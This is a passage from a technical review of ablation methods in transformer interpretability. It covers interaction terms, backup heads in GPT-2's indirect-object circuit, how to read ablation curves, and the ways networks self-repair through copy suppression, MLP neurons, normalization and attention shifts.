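Redundancy makes INT negative, because A adds less when B is already working, and makes xINT positive, because removing A does more damage when B is gone. In this example, A's bypass consists only of B. In a real model, INT compares a head with all its surroundings at once, so a negative value suggests that the head has a substitute somewhere but doesn't show which component it is. Several backup heads in GPT-2 have a negative INT but almost no cross-interaction with the Name Movers.

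### How large the interaction gets

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what controls the size of INT. If δ_M is the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in its bypass, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature)

H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the margin curves as the residual stream changes, averaged over the region between the four runs. INT is therefore small if the prompts are so similar that M or its bypass hardly changes, or if the later layers respond almost linearly. When the patched outputs of six IOI heads were moved gradually from clean to corrupted, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

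To see how much this matters in practice, they ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for a task on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced them with three different ones. It was 0.603 for a task on gender bias and 0.513 for Greater-Than, in which the model has to name a year later than a given one. The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL and 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

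Most heads have almost no effect on any one task, so some of the disagreement may come from changes in the ranking of heads that hardly matter. High agreement isn't always a good sign either. Prompts that swap the two names both contain a repeated name, so heads that detect the repetition behave much the same on both, and all four Induction Heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE when these prompts are used.

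Artificial test models have a similar limitation. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers whose workings are known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models from a common benchmark. A method for locating behaviour could do well on these models and still fail on a trained model with redundant parts.

When a researcher noises a whole set S, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' multi-component theorem splits the damage into three sums:

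D(S) = Σ PIE + Σ INT + Σ xINT

The first two sums run over the single components in S, and together they equal the total damage from removing each component alone. The third sum runs over every group of two or more components in S. This is the Möbius expansion again, with each single-component damage split into two terms. Single-head scores leave out the third sum, so they can't predict the damage from removing several heads at once.

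The theorem also applies to faithfulness tests, because they ablate everything outside the circuit. The score therefore includes the interactions among all the ablated parts. These interactions can be large. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the IOI margin less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit.

### When the surplus comes from the measure

Two heads can contribute independently to the margin and still look like substitutes if the researcher measures accuracy. Suppose the margin on a prompt is 3, heads A and B each add 2, and everything else subtracts 1. Removing either head leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both leaves −1, so it answers incorrectly. The losses in margin are 2, 2 and 4, which is additive. The losses in accuracy are 0, 0 and 1, the same as for an OR pair.

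Averaging over many prompts softens the threshold but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each head adds exactly 1.5 on every prompt:

| Average margin | Intact accuracy | One head removed | Both removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 13.1 points | 49.9 points |
| 1 | 84.1% | 30.9% | 2.3% | 106.6 points | 81.9 points |

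In the first row, the joint loss is almost four times the sum of the individual losses, so the heads look like substitutes. In the second, it is smaller than the sum, so they seem to depend on each other. The rows differ only in the starting margin. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a threshold can distort the results of single ablations in both directions. It can hide heads that contribute a lot, or make the whole effect seem to come from the one head whose removal happens to change the answer.

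*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) runs into this problem. The study gave vision-language models a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed the answer from the usual colour to the one in the picture in 68.4% of cases. The study also ablated heads one at a time, to tell whether a few heads carried the effect or the whole group shared it, but scored these ablations by how often the answer changed. If ablating the group changes an answer that no single ablation changes, the heads may be covering for each other, or each may make a small, independent contribution to the margin. Comparing the joint loss in margin with the sum of the single losses would show which explanation is right.

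*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two cases, in models with about a billion parameters, where ablating a circuit reduced the margin but left the top answer essentially unchanged, so accuracy alone would miss the damage. The paper sensibly recommends reporting both accuracy and margin. It also links the pattern to redundancy, but a model with no redundancy would show the same pattern if its margin were large enough to stay positive after the ablation.

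Like accuracy, some continuous measures can show superadditive damage even when the heads don't interact. KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved, grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If a model chooses between two answers with a logit margin of 2, and two heads each add 0.5 to that margin, removing one head gives a KL divergence of 0.015 and removing both gives 0.067, more than twice the sum of the single effects. *Gotta Catch them all* measured its ratios of 1.27 to 1.48 with KL divergence, so they could arise without interaction between the heads.

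## How should an ablation curve be read?

An ablation curve shows how a model's performance changes as a researcher removes more and more heads. Heads that don't interact at all can produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall, so that shape alone doesn't show that the heads are redundant.

### Building a curve

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ablate each head alone and record the damage, D(h).
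2. Rank the heads by that damage, usually with the largest first.
3. Ablate the top head, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on.
4. Plot the margin against k, the number of heads removed.

It is best to rank the heads on one set of prompts and plot the curve on another. Otherwise, heads that looked important by chance will look important again.

The curve needs a second line for comparison, the margin expected if the heads did not interact:

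additive prediction = Y(∅) − [D(h₁) + … + D(hₖ)]

The additive prediction minus the measured margin equals the sum of all interaction terms among the removed heads. The damage is superadditive where the measured curve falls below the prediction and subadditive where it lies above.

Suppose four heads together produce a margin of 4. The last column shows the additive prediction once all four are gone:

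| Arrangement | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Predicted at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, each head adds 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant, any one head is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Serial, the model needs all four | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Additive but unequal, largest first | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same unequal heads, smallest first | 4 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

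The four unequal heads add 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and they do not interact. Removing the largest first gives a steep drop that levels off, which somewhat resembles the curve for a serial chain. If the smallest is removed first, the curve falls slowly and then steeply, somewhat as it would with redundant heads. To tell that the heads are independent, we have to compare each curve with the additive prediction, which it matches.

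Michel and colleagues pruned attention heads starting with those to which the error was least sensitive. Their models lost 20% to 40% of their heads before performance fell noticeably. Redundancy could explain that plateau, but with this pruning order, so could independent heads of unequal importance.

### The order of removal

The order of removal affects the damage at intermediate steps, but not the total damage once the whole set of heads is removed. At each step, the extra damage is the damage from removing that head alone plus the effect of its interactions with the heads already removed.

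Suppose head U finds the answer and passes it to heads A and B, either of which can write it to the output. The intact margin is 4. Removing U alone reduces it to 0, while removing A or B alone has no effect. If we remove the heads cumulatively, starting with the largest individual effect (U, A, B), the margin falls to 0 at the first step and stays there, matching the additive prediction. If we remove them in the order A, B, U, the margin stays at 4 after A and drops to 0 after B, when the additive prediction is still 4. Only the second curve shows that A and B are perfect substitutes.

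The choice of ranking makes a large difference in the IOI circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each head of GPT-2 small on its own, the margin fell most for an S-Inhibition Head (by 1.21) and an Induction Head (by 1.08). Name Movers 10.0 and 9.9 came tenth and twelfth. The third Name Mover, 9.6, came 142nd out of 144, because noising it raised the margin by 0.47. If heads were removed in this order, 9.6 would be left until almost the end. Ranking by denoising puts the three Name Movers in the first three places and most of the heads that detect the repeated name far down the list.

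One remedy is to rank the remaining heads again after each ablation, keeping the heads already removed ablated. A backup that does little in the intact model can then move up the ranking once its primary head is ablated, and the curve falls sooner than with a fixed ranking. If the two curves differ by more than sampling noise, the heads interact. Choosing ten heads this way in GPT-2 small takes 1,395 single-head tests instead of 144.

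Re-ranking the heads after an ablation finds only some of the backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads other than the Name Movers by how much removing each one changed the output. In the intact model, none of the eight documented backups made the top 20. After they removed the Name Movers and ranked the rest again, an average of three of the eight did. Heads that matter in both conditions still ranked above most of the backups.

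Re-ranking also misses some arrangements of heads completely. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the behaviour, then after one is removed, either of the remaining two is still enough without the other. Both still score zero, so the scores give no basis for picking either one next.

### Random controls

Removing many heads can hurt a model whatever those heads do. To find out how much of the damage is specific to the chosen heads, a researcher compares it with the damage from removing random sets of heads. Each random set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, because the typical effect of removing a head varies with depth.

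Gong and colleagues' measurements on small sets of heads show why the layer matters:

| Heads removed | Margin lost |
|---|---|
| The three Name Movers | 0.28 |
| Three other heads from the same layers | 0.09 |
| Three random heads from any layer | −0.15 |
| Three random heads chosen to match the damage | 0.30 |
| The four S-Inhibition Heads | 1.31 |

The Name Movers look responsible for 0.43 of the margin when compared with random heads from any layer, but only 0.19 when compared with heads from their own layers. The fourth row shows that ablating unrelated heads can do as much damage as ablating the Name Movers, so a small effect, such as a loss of 0.28, doesn't identify a set of heads as part of the circuit.

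A claim of superadditive damage also needs the joint and summed single-head damage of the random sets as a control. Comparing the differences between joint and summed damage is safer than comparing their ratios, because the summed damage of random heads is often close to zero, and dividing by it can give any ratio.

### Name Movers and their backups

The 1.9 ratio for the IOI heads comes from three comparisons that Gong and colleagues made with zero ablation, starting from a margin of 2.57:

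| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The damage is superadditive only when both groups are removed. Removing the backups adds 0.30 to the damage while the Name Movers are in place and 1.02 once the Name Movers are gone, so the interaction between the groups is 0.72. A researcher who plotted only the first three removals, or only the eight backups, would have missed this interaction.

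The backup heads gradually matter more as Name Movers are removed. Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers one at a time, starting with the one whose removal did the most damage, and at each stage measured the further damage from removing a single backup. The average rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and finally 0.102, while for random control heads it stayed between 0.009 and 0.017. With all three Name Movers gone, the damage from removing each of the eight backups individually adds up to about 0.82, less than the 1.02 from removing them together, so the backups also seem to compensate partly for one another.

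Some excess is unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues chose these eight heads for what they did after the Name Movers were knocked out. The evidence from the random control for the ratio is also limited, because Gong and colleagues describe a random set of the same size as "approximately additive" but give no figures.

With all 11 heads removed, about half the margin remains, and the model still scores the right name above the wrong one on 71% of the prompts. A bigger drop would not necessarily mean a better list of backups. Removing the Name Movers along with eight heads that a gradient-based method ranked highest lowered accuracy to 18%, but none of those eight was a documented backup. Removing heads earlier in the chain can cause this kind of drop even if those heads don't substitute for anything.

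### A ratio of 14 in sorting models

A much larger ratio comes from *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had four layers, with four attention heads and one MLP per layer, for a total of 20 components. The training lists contained three to seven numbers, and the test lists eight to eleven.

Ye ranked the components by gradient size, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in a component's weights, and separately by the accuracy lost when each component was ablated alone. The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal, where their average correlation was 0.72, but much less on sorting, where it was 0.27. Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places lower.

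On the sorting task, removing one Bloat head lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing the Bloat heads together lowered it by 43.8 points. If the heads did not interact, the expected joint loss would be the sum of the single losses. The ratio of the joint loss to the average single loss, about 14, therefore overstates the excess by a factor equal to the number of heads removed.

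Ye does not state how many Bloats the joint test removed. If it removed two, the additive prediction is 6.2 points, and the measured drop is about 7 times that. Two may be too few, because a separate test that removed the top two Bloats caused a drop of only 25.4 points. Across the ten sorting models, 35 heads counted as Bloats, or 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed every Bloat in each model, the prediction rises to about 11 points, and the measured drop is about 4 times that.

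Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. In one model, a single removal lowered accuracy by 9 points and joint removal lowered it by 14, less than the 18 expected from two independent components. In two others, single removals lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on average, but joint removal took it from above 70% to zero.

Ye scored accuracy and counted a list as correct only if every number was right, so some of the excess may come from the scoring threshold. Measuring the margin would help settle this. The experiment shows that single ablations badly underestimated the joint effect in most of these models, but it does not show that the heads compensated for each other.

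The sorting results can support nearly the opposite of Ye's conclusion that gradients overvalue the Bloats. Gradients ranked the Bloats highly and single ablations made them look unimportant, but removing two of them together lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the top two Hidden Heroes. Single ablation may have been the more misleading guide on this task, though the losses varied too much between models to be sure. The reversal results fit Ye's conclusion better, since removing the top two Hidden Heroes lowered performance by 36.4 points and removing the top two Bloats lowered it by 10.1.

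### Additive or redundant?

Several other studies have removed heads jointly, and their results are harder to classify than their descriptions suggest.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the induction heads in a small model as additive. The model received two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image that matched one of them, and had to give the third image's label. It had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and it was right 99.99% of the time. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer lowered its accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head in that layer made almost no difference.

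Singh and colleagues then tested the other end of the curve by removing all the second-layer heads except one. The model reached about 98% with only the strongest head, and roughly the same with only the other seven. They took this as a sign that the weaker heads add up to replace the strongest.

The accuracy results look more like redundancy. The model can still do the task without either the strongest head or the other seven, and the two accuracy losses add up to only a few points. Removing all eight would presumably leave the model guessing between the two labels, at 50% or worse. The heads could still be additive in the margin, since a model this close to perfect accuracy can lose a lot of margin before it makes mistakes. Singh and colleagues also describe the heads as redundant and warn that removing heads one at a time can be misleading.

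The same ambiguity arises with much larger sets. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped the heads of GPT-2 small using only the model's weights, by measuring how closely the directions one head writes to match those a later head reads from. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads. Wang tested the group's function on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the copy only by looking back at the first block, so the drop in its error from the first block to the second measures copying from context.

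Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with averages removed 94.7% of that improvement, and replacing those of only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, so the loss was specific to the group.

Wang attributes the extra 34 points to redundant machinery in the other 25 heads, which had almost no effect individually. But 34 points spread over 25 heads is about 1.4 points each. Effects that small would be hard to notice individually and would still add up to 34 points without any redundancy. The missing measurement is the damage from removing only those 25 heads. About 34 points would mean that the two subgroups' effects are additive. Less would mean that the subgroups substitute for each other, and more would mean that their effects overlap, for example because some of the 25 supply information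 to the induction heads.

Wang repeated the test on six models up to Pythia-2.8B. Random controls are harder to construct in the larger models because the group can include more than half the heads in a layer. Any random set with the same number of heads in that layer must then overlap with the group. Wang therefore also reports controls matched only for total size.

The sycophancy ratios of 1.27 to 1.48 in *Gotta Catch them all* are also hard to interpret because they are based on KL divergence. If ten heads each pushed the logits equally far in the same direction, removing them all would do about ten times the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, even without any interaction. If they pushed in unrelated directions, the ratio would be about 1. The reported ratios are well within that range.

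An experiment on directions in the residual stream gives better evidence of redundancy in the same model, a version of Google's Gemma-2. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for flattery and 86% for agreement out of warmth. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. Evidently, something else could sustain the behaviour. But the removal affected only the last token at one layer, so later layers may have read the same information from earlier tokens. That would be redundancy between token positions, which doesn't require a backup head.

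### Why removing every head can do less damage

An ablation curve can rise as more heads are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the IOI margin by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Ablating only the circuit also lowered the margin more on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the difference.

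Removing a head here meant replacing its output with its output on a second prompt, which used the same template with different names. Since only heads move information between positions, replacing all of them leaves the last position with no information about the original names, and the model behaves there as it would on the second prompt. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in that prompt, so the margin between them should average about zero. The intact margin was therefore probably about 3.7.

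Removing only the circuit lowers the margin by 4.75, from 3.7 to about −1.1, so the model scores the wrong name above the correct one.

The other 118 heads cause this. Removing them lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. They still carry information about the names in the original prompt, and without the circuit that information points to the wrong name, perhaps because "John" occurs twice.

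A curve that removed the circuit first would therefore drop from about 3.7 to −1.1 and then rise to zero. Removing the circuit alone would do 129% of the damage done by removing all the heads. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. A negative interaction usually suggests that the parts depend on each other, but here it includes a reversal, with the same heads helping in one condition and doing harm in the other.

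### Which heads substitute for which?

An ablation curve that removes the 26 circuit heads cumulatively, one at a time, covers only 27 of the roughly 67 million possible combinations of removed heads, counting the intact model. It can show that the heads interact, but identifying which ones do requires ablating other combinations.

The total effect of an ablation can hide overlap between components, as in the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated these layers on Greater-Than, the task of naming a later year. With layers numbered from zero, ablating MLP 1 lowered the margin by 0.37 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11. This is 0.22 more than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that the two layers' functions partly overlap. The excess for MLP 2 and MLP 3 was 0.13, which suggests that they overlap too.

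The other pairs have the opposite effect. MLP 0 supplies information to the three layers after it, so its interactions with them are all negative, between −0.29 and −0.39. The interactions for all six pairs sum to −0.73. Unless interactions among three or four layers outweigh this, an ablation curve through all four layers would end above its additive prediction. The layers would look like a simple chain, and the curve's total would hide the overlap between MLP 2 and its neighbours.

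The IOI backups are just as mixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much more damage each backup's removal did once the three Name Movers were gone, using outputs from prompts with other names instead of zeros:

| Backup head | Damage, Name Movers intact | Added damage once they are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | +0.26 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
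| 9.7 | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

Head 11.2 changes the most, by 0.60. In the intact model, it mostly writes the wrong name and lowers the margin. More than half of the change comes from the head no longer lowering the margin, and the rest is new support for the right answer. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 look the most like spare Name Movers because they attend to the right name and copy it, but removing any one of them does about the same damage whether or not the Name Movers are present.

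## How does the rest of the network compensate?

Backup heads only partly explain why a model still works without its primary heads. When Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers, about half of the compensation from the remaining heads came from heads that weren't backups. Components that suppress the right answer can suppress it less, and the final normalization can scale up whatever remains. Both effects make the removal look less harmful, though neither is a second copy of the missing head.

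### Heads that suppress the expected answer

A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token that the model is about to predict, if that token has already appeared in the text. The two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small are examples. On an IOI prompt, the process has three steps:

1. The Name Movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the end of the sentence.
2. The copy-suppression head reads this signal and attends back to the earlier "Mary".
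3. It writes an output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, look for such heads using only the model's weights. They run two tests on a sample of 2,048 tokens. The first checks whether the model's output direction for a token would make the head attend to that token. The second checks whether attending to the token would lower its logit more than almost any other token's logit. A head needs a high score on both tests to qualify.

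Without the Name Movers, the signal in step 1 is much weaker. McDougall and colleagues found that the head then attends about equally to "Mary" and "John". It lowers both logits by about the same amount, so it no longer reduces the margin between them.

Rushing and Nanda give an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 2, ablating the earlier component lowers the logit by only 0.6, because the later component's subtraction of 1.4 disappears too. The drop is small even though no other component has taken over the earlier one's function.

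This kind of repair requires the later component to respond to the earlier one. If both respond separately to a third component, ablating the earlier one does not stop the later one from suppressing the answer. The repair is also limited, because once a head has stopped suppressing the answer, it can compensate further only by starting to support the answer, as head 10.7 did in GPT-2 small.

### Opposing neurons in MLP layers

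Some neurons in late MLP layers work in a similar way. McGrath and colleagues had seen whole MLP layers push the answer down less after an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring only its total effect would miss the neurons that lower it.

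A single neuron can do a noticeable share of the compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens examined, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. But the neurons involved vary from one prompt to the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens, so a researcher couldn't block the compensation by ablating a short, fixed list of neurons.

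Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly after an ablation, some up and some down, and that these changes largely cancel. The few strongest repairing neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's net repair, which makes their role easy to overstate.

### Heads that contribute more

It is less clear why some heads contribute more after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task, such as copying a name, and that the first one to do it also leaves a signal that the task is done. If that head fails, the signal is missing and a later head would do the task instead. They present this as speculation, and it leaves open whether backup heads become active only after the ablation or were responding all along.

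Gupta and colleagues tested part of this idea in Pythia models. They studied "retrieval heads", which attend to the right name and raise its logit, much like the Name Movers. In one condition, they ablated these heads completely. In the other, they removed the heads' output only from the input of selected later heads.

Copy-suppression heads suppressed less even when they lost only the direct input from the primary head. Backup heads contributed more after the complete ablation, but not when they lost only that direct input, so they seem to respond to some wider change in the network. This doesn't fit well with a simple "task complete" signal that passes straight from a primary head to its backup, though the signal could still travel through components in between.

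Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters to the answer. After ablating the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, they held the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, about half the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution that it prevented. Other components may have made up part of the difference.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

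Normalization can compensate for an ablation even if no other component changes its output. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's norm, so if the ablation reduces that norm, every remaining contribution grows.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. One supports the right answer, and the other has nothing to do with it:

| | Support for the answer | Unrelated | Length |
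|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Intact stream | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Here the margin is the support for the answer multiplied by 15 and divided by the stream's length. In the intact network, the stream's length is 15 and the margin is 9, of which head A contributes 4. Removing head A reduces the support to 5 and the stream's length to 13, so the margin becomes 5 × 15/13 = 5.77. The margin falls by 3.23 instead of 4 because normalization compensates for the other 0.77.

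Rushing and Nanda give a general formula for a case like this, where no later component can respond:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect of the head)

S and S′ are the normalization factors before and after the ablation. In the example, this gives (15/13 − 1) × 9 + (15/13) × (−4) = 1.38 − 4.62 = −3.23. Dividing by a smaller factor boosts the whole original logit and also slightly magnifies the loss from removing the head. The boost is usually larger than the added loss, because a token's logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution to it. With a logit of 15, shrinking the factor by just 2% adds about 0.3, offsetting more than half the loss of a head that contributed 0.5.

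Ablations tend to reduce the norm of the residual stream because components that support the same token often write in similar directions. Removing a head that partly cancels the rest would increase the norm, and normalization would then add to the damage.

Normalization can raise the correct token's logit by more than the loss of a head lowers it. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, that logit sometimes rose, although the head had been supporting the correct token. Only the normalization after that head could have compensated for its removal.

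### Attention that shifts to other positions

Compensation also occurs inside individual heads. A head computes a score aⱼ for each position j, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights sⱼ that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values vⱼ that it reads from those positions:

o = Σ sⱼvⱼ

Because the weights must add up to 1, any weight that one position loses goes to the others. If those positions hold the same information, the output stays the same. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, illustrate this with three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0:

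| Scores ablated | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

This is an OR gate between token positions. It also affects methods that use gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to one score is

∂o/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(vⱼ − o)

For the first position, the gradient with respect to the score is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. This gradient is zero whenever a position's value equals the head's current output, so both positions that supply the answer appear to have no influence.

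This mechanism hides the effect of ablating the earlier components that determine where the head attends. Ablating one of them may lower an attention score without changing what the head copies. It doesn't hide the effect of ablating the head itself, since that removes the head's output whatever the attention weights are.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They started from the most important 1% of attention weights and counted cases where all the positions with appreciable weight had nearly the same effect on the answer. Every input contained some, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The counts depend on the chosen thresholds and don't measure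 how much of the model's final answer this protects.

When the positions hold different information, a shift in attention changes the output, as it does when copy suppression weakens in IOI.

### Accounting for the lost contribution

Gupta and colleagues combine these responses in one equation:

H = D − R − B − N

- H is the output harm, the amount by which the margin falls.
- D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads.
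- R is the suppression release, the rise in the copy-suppression heads' direct contribution.
- B is the backup response, the total change in the direct contributions of all other heads and the MLP layers.
- N is the effect of the final normalization.

They measure every direct contribution with the normalization factor from the intact run. The equation is then true by definition, because N is the part of the change in the margin that the components' contributions don't explain. Shifts in attention and opposing MLP neurons have no terms of their own and affect the margin through R or B.

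In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues zeroed the retrieval heads in order of their direct contribution. With ten heads removed, the margin fell by 0.97 logits less than the contribution those heads had made:

| Source of repair | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression release (R) | 0.32 | 33% |
| Backup response (B) | 0.51 | 53% |
| Normalization (N) | 0.14 | 14% |
| Total (D − H) | 0.97 | 100% |

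The copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by 0.41 in the intact network. By this point, that suppression had fallen by more than three quarters, which limits how much more these heads can help as the damage grows. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice as large as the gain from reduced suppression.

Normalization never restored more than 0.21, and it became slightly harmful after about 140 heads had been ablated. The average margin was still positive at that point, so the harm most likely arose because the ablations had begun to increase the norm of the residual stream.

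The "backup response" includes the effects of retrieval heads that are still running and of MLP neurons that suppress the answer less. It is also a net figure, so decreases in some heads can offset a large increase in another. A B of 0.51 therefore doesn't mean that backup heads replaced 0.51 logits of lost copying.

The balance between the terms can differ greatly even when the damage is the same. Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from two Pythia models and measured the response on 2,000 new prompts:

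| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed (D) | 0.797 | 0.795 |
| Suppression release (R) | 0.583 | −0.045 |
| Change in other heads (part of B) | 0.171 | 1.106 |
| Change in MLP layers (part of B) | −0.010 | −0.085 |
| Normalization (N) | 0.120 | 0.045 |
| Output harm (H) | −0.067 | −0.226 |

Both models ended up with a slightly larger margin than before. Most of the repair in Pythia-410M came from weaker suppression, while nearly all of it in Pythia-1B came from other heads. On a separate set of prompts, a single head in Pythia-1B had supplied at least 90% of the positive response.

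Holding that head at its intact output raised the harm by only 0.10 logits, even though the head looks essential, and the model still did better than before the damage. When Gupta and colleagues also held the copy-suppression heads at their intact outputs, the harm rose to 0.815, about the full contribution removed. With the backup head unable to respond, the signal for the right name stayed weak, which probably led the copy-suppression heads to suppress it less. Each mechanism can therefore compensate when the other is unavailable. The equation measures how much each one contributed to the repair, but not how much the model would lose without it.

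The network can also compensate for heads that are damaged rather than removed. In another test on Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads with only 4 bits of precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### How much of the repair is normalization?

Published estimates of normalization's role seem to disagree widely, but they measure different things:

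| Study | Intervention | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on unrelated text | Share of the head's direct effect that normalization restores | About 30% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zero ten heads in GPT-2 XL | Share of all repair | About 14% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap in the signal for the opposite answer | Share of the change in one later unit's contribution | At most 4.5% |
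| Gong and colleagues | Zero heads, with normalization frozen | How well their method ranks the documented backups | Rises from 0.941 to 0.983 |

Rushing and Nanda calculated their 30% figure for normalization as a share of the head's direct effect. They describe it that way in one place, but elsewhere they call it a share of self-repair. The two shares can differ widely. If a head contributes 1.0 and the network restores 0.5, with 0.3 of that coming from normalization, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the repair. They also limited the value for each token to between 0% and 100%, so any token where normalization did harm counts as zero. They treat the figure as a rough sign that the effect matters.

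Another likely reason Rushing and Nanda's figure is higher than the one for GPT-2 XL is that they tracked the correct token's whole logit, while Gupta and colleagues tracked a difference between two logits. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has 11, scaling both up by 2% adds 0.30 to the logit for "Mary" but only 0.08 to the difference.

Ahmad and colleagues studied models that judged whether a statement was true or false, in which one or two neurons carried about half of that judgement. They replaced the signal in these neurons with the one from the opposite statement and measured how much the contribution of later units changed. For three example units, each from a different model, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change, and no more than 0.6% when the replacement signal was of normal strength. In half the cases they tabulate, normalization would have pushed the contribution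 in the opposite direction to the change they measured.

Two features of this experiment keep the 4.5% figure low. Deleting a signal usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but replacing it with its opposite may not. Rescaling can also change only the size of a unit's contribution, not its sign, and these units switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it. The figure is therefore good evidence that normalization didn't cause those reversals, but weak evidence about ordinary ablations. Ahmad and colleagues still recommend freezing normalization in experiments that delete a component.

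Gong and colleagues froze normalization while testing a method that ranks heads by how much their ablation effects grow once the Name Movers are removed. They scored the method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen head from the rest. With normalization frozen, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had apparently made many unrelated heads look more important after the Name Movers' removal. Freezing it made the documented backups easier to pick out, but this doesn't show whether normalization supplies a large or small share of the total repair.

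### Layers that reverse the one before

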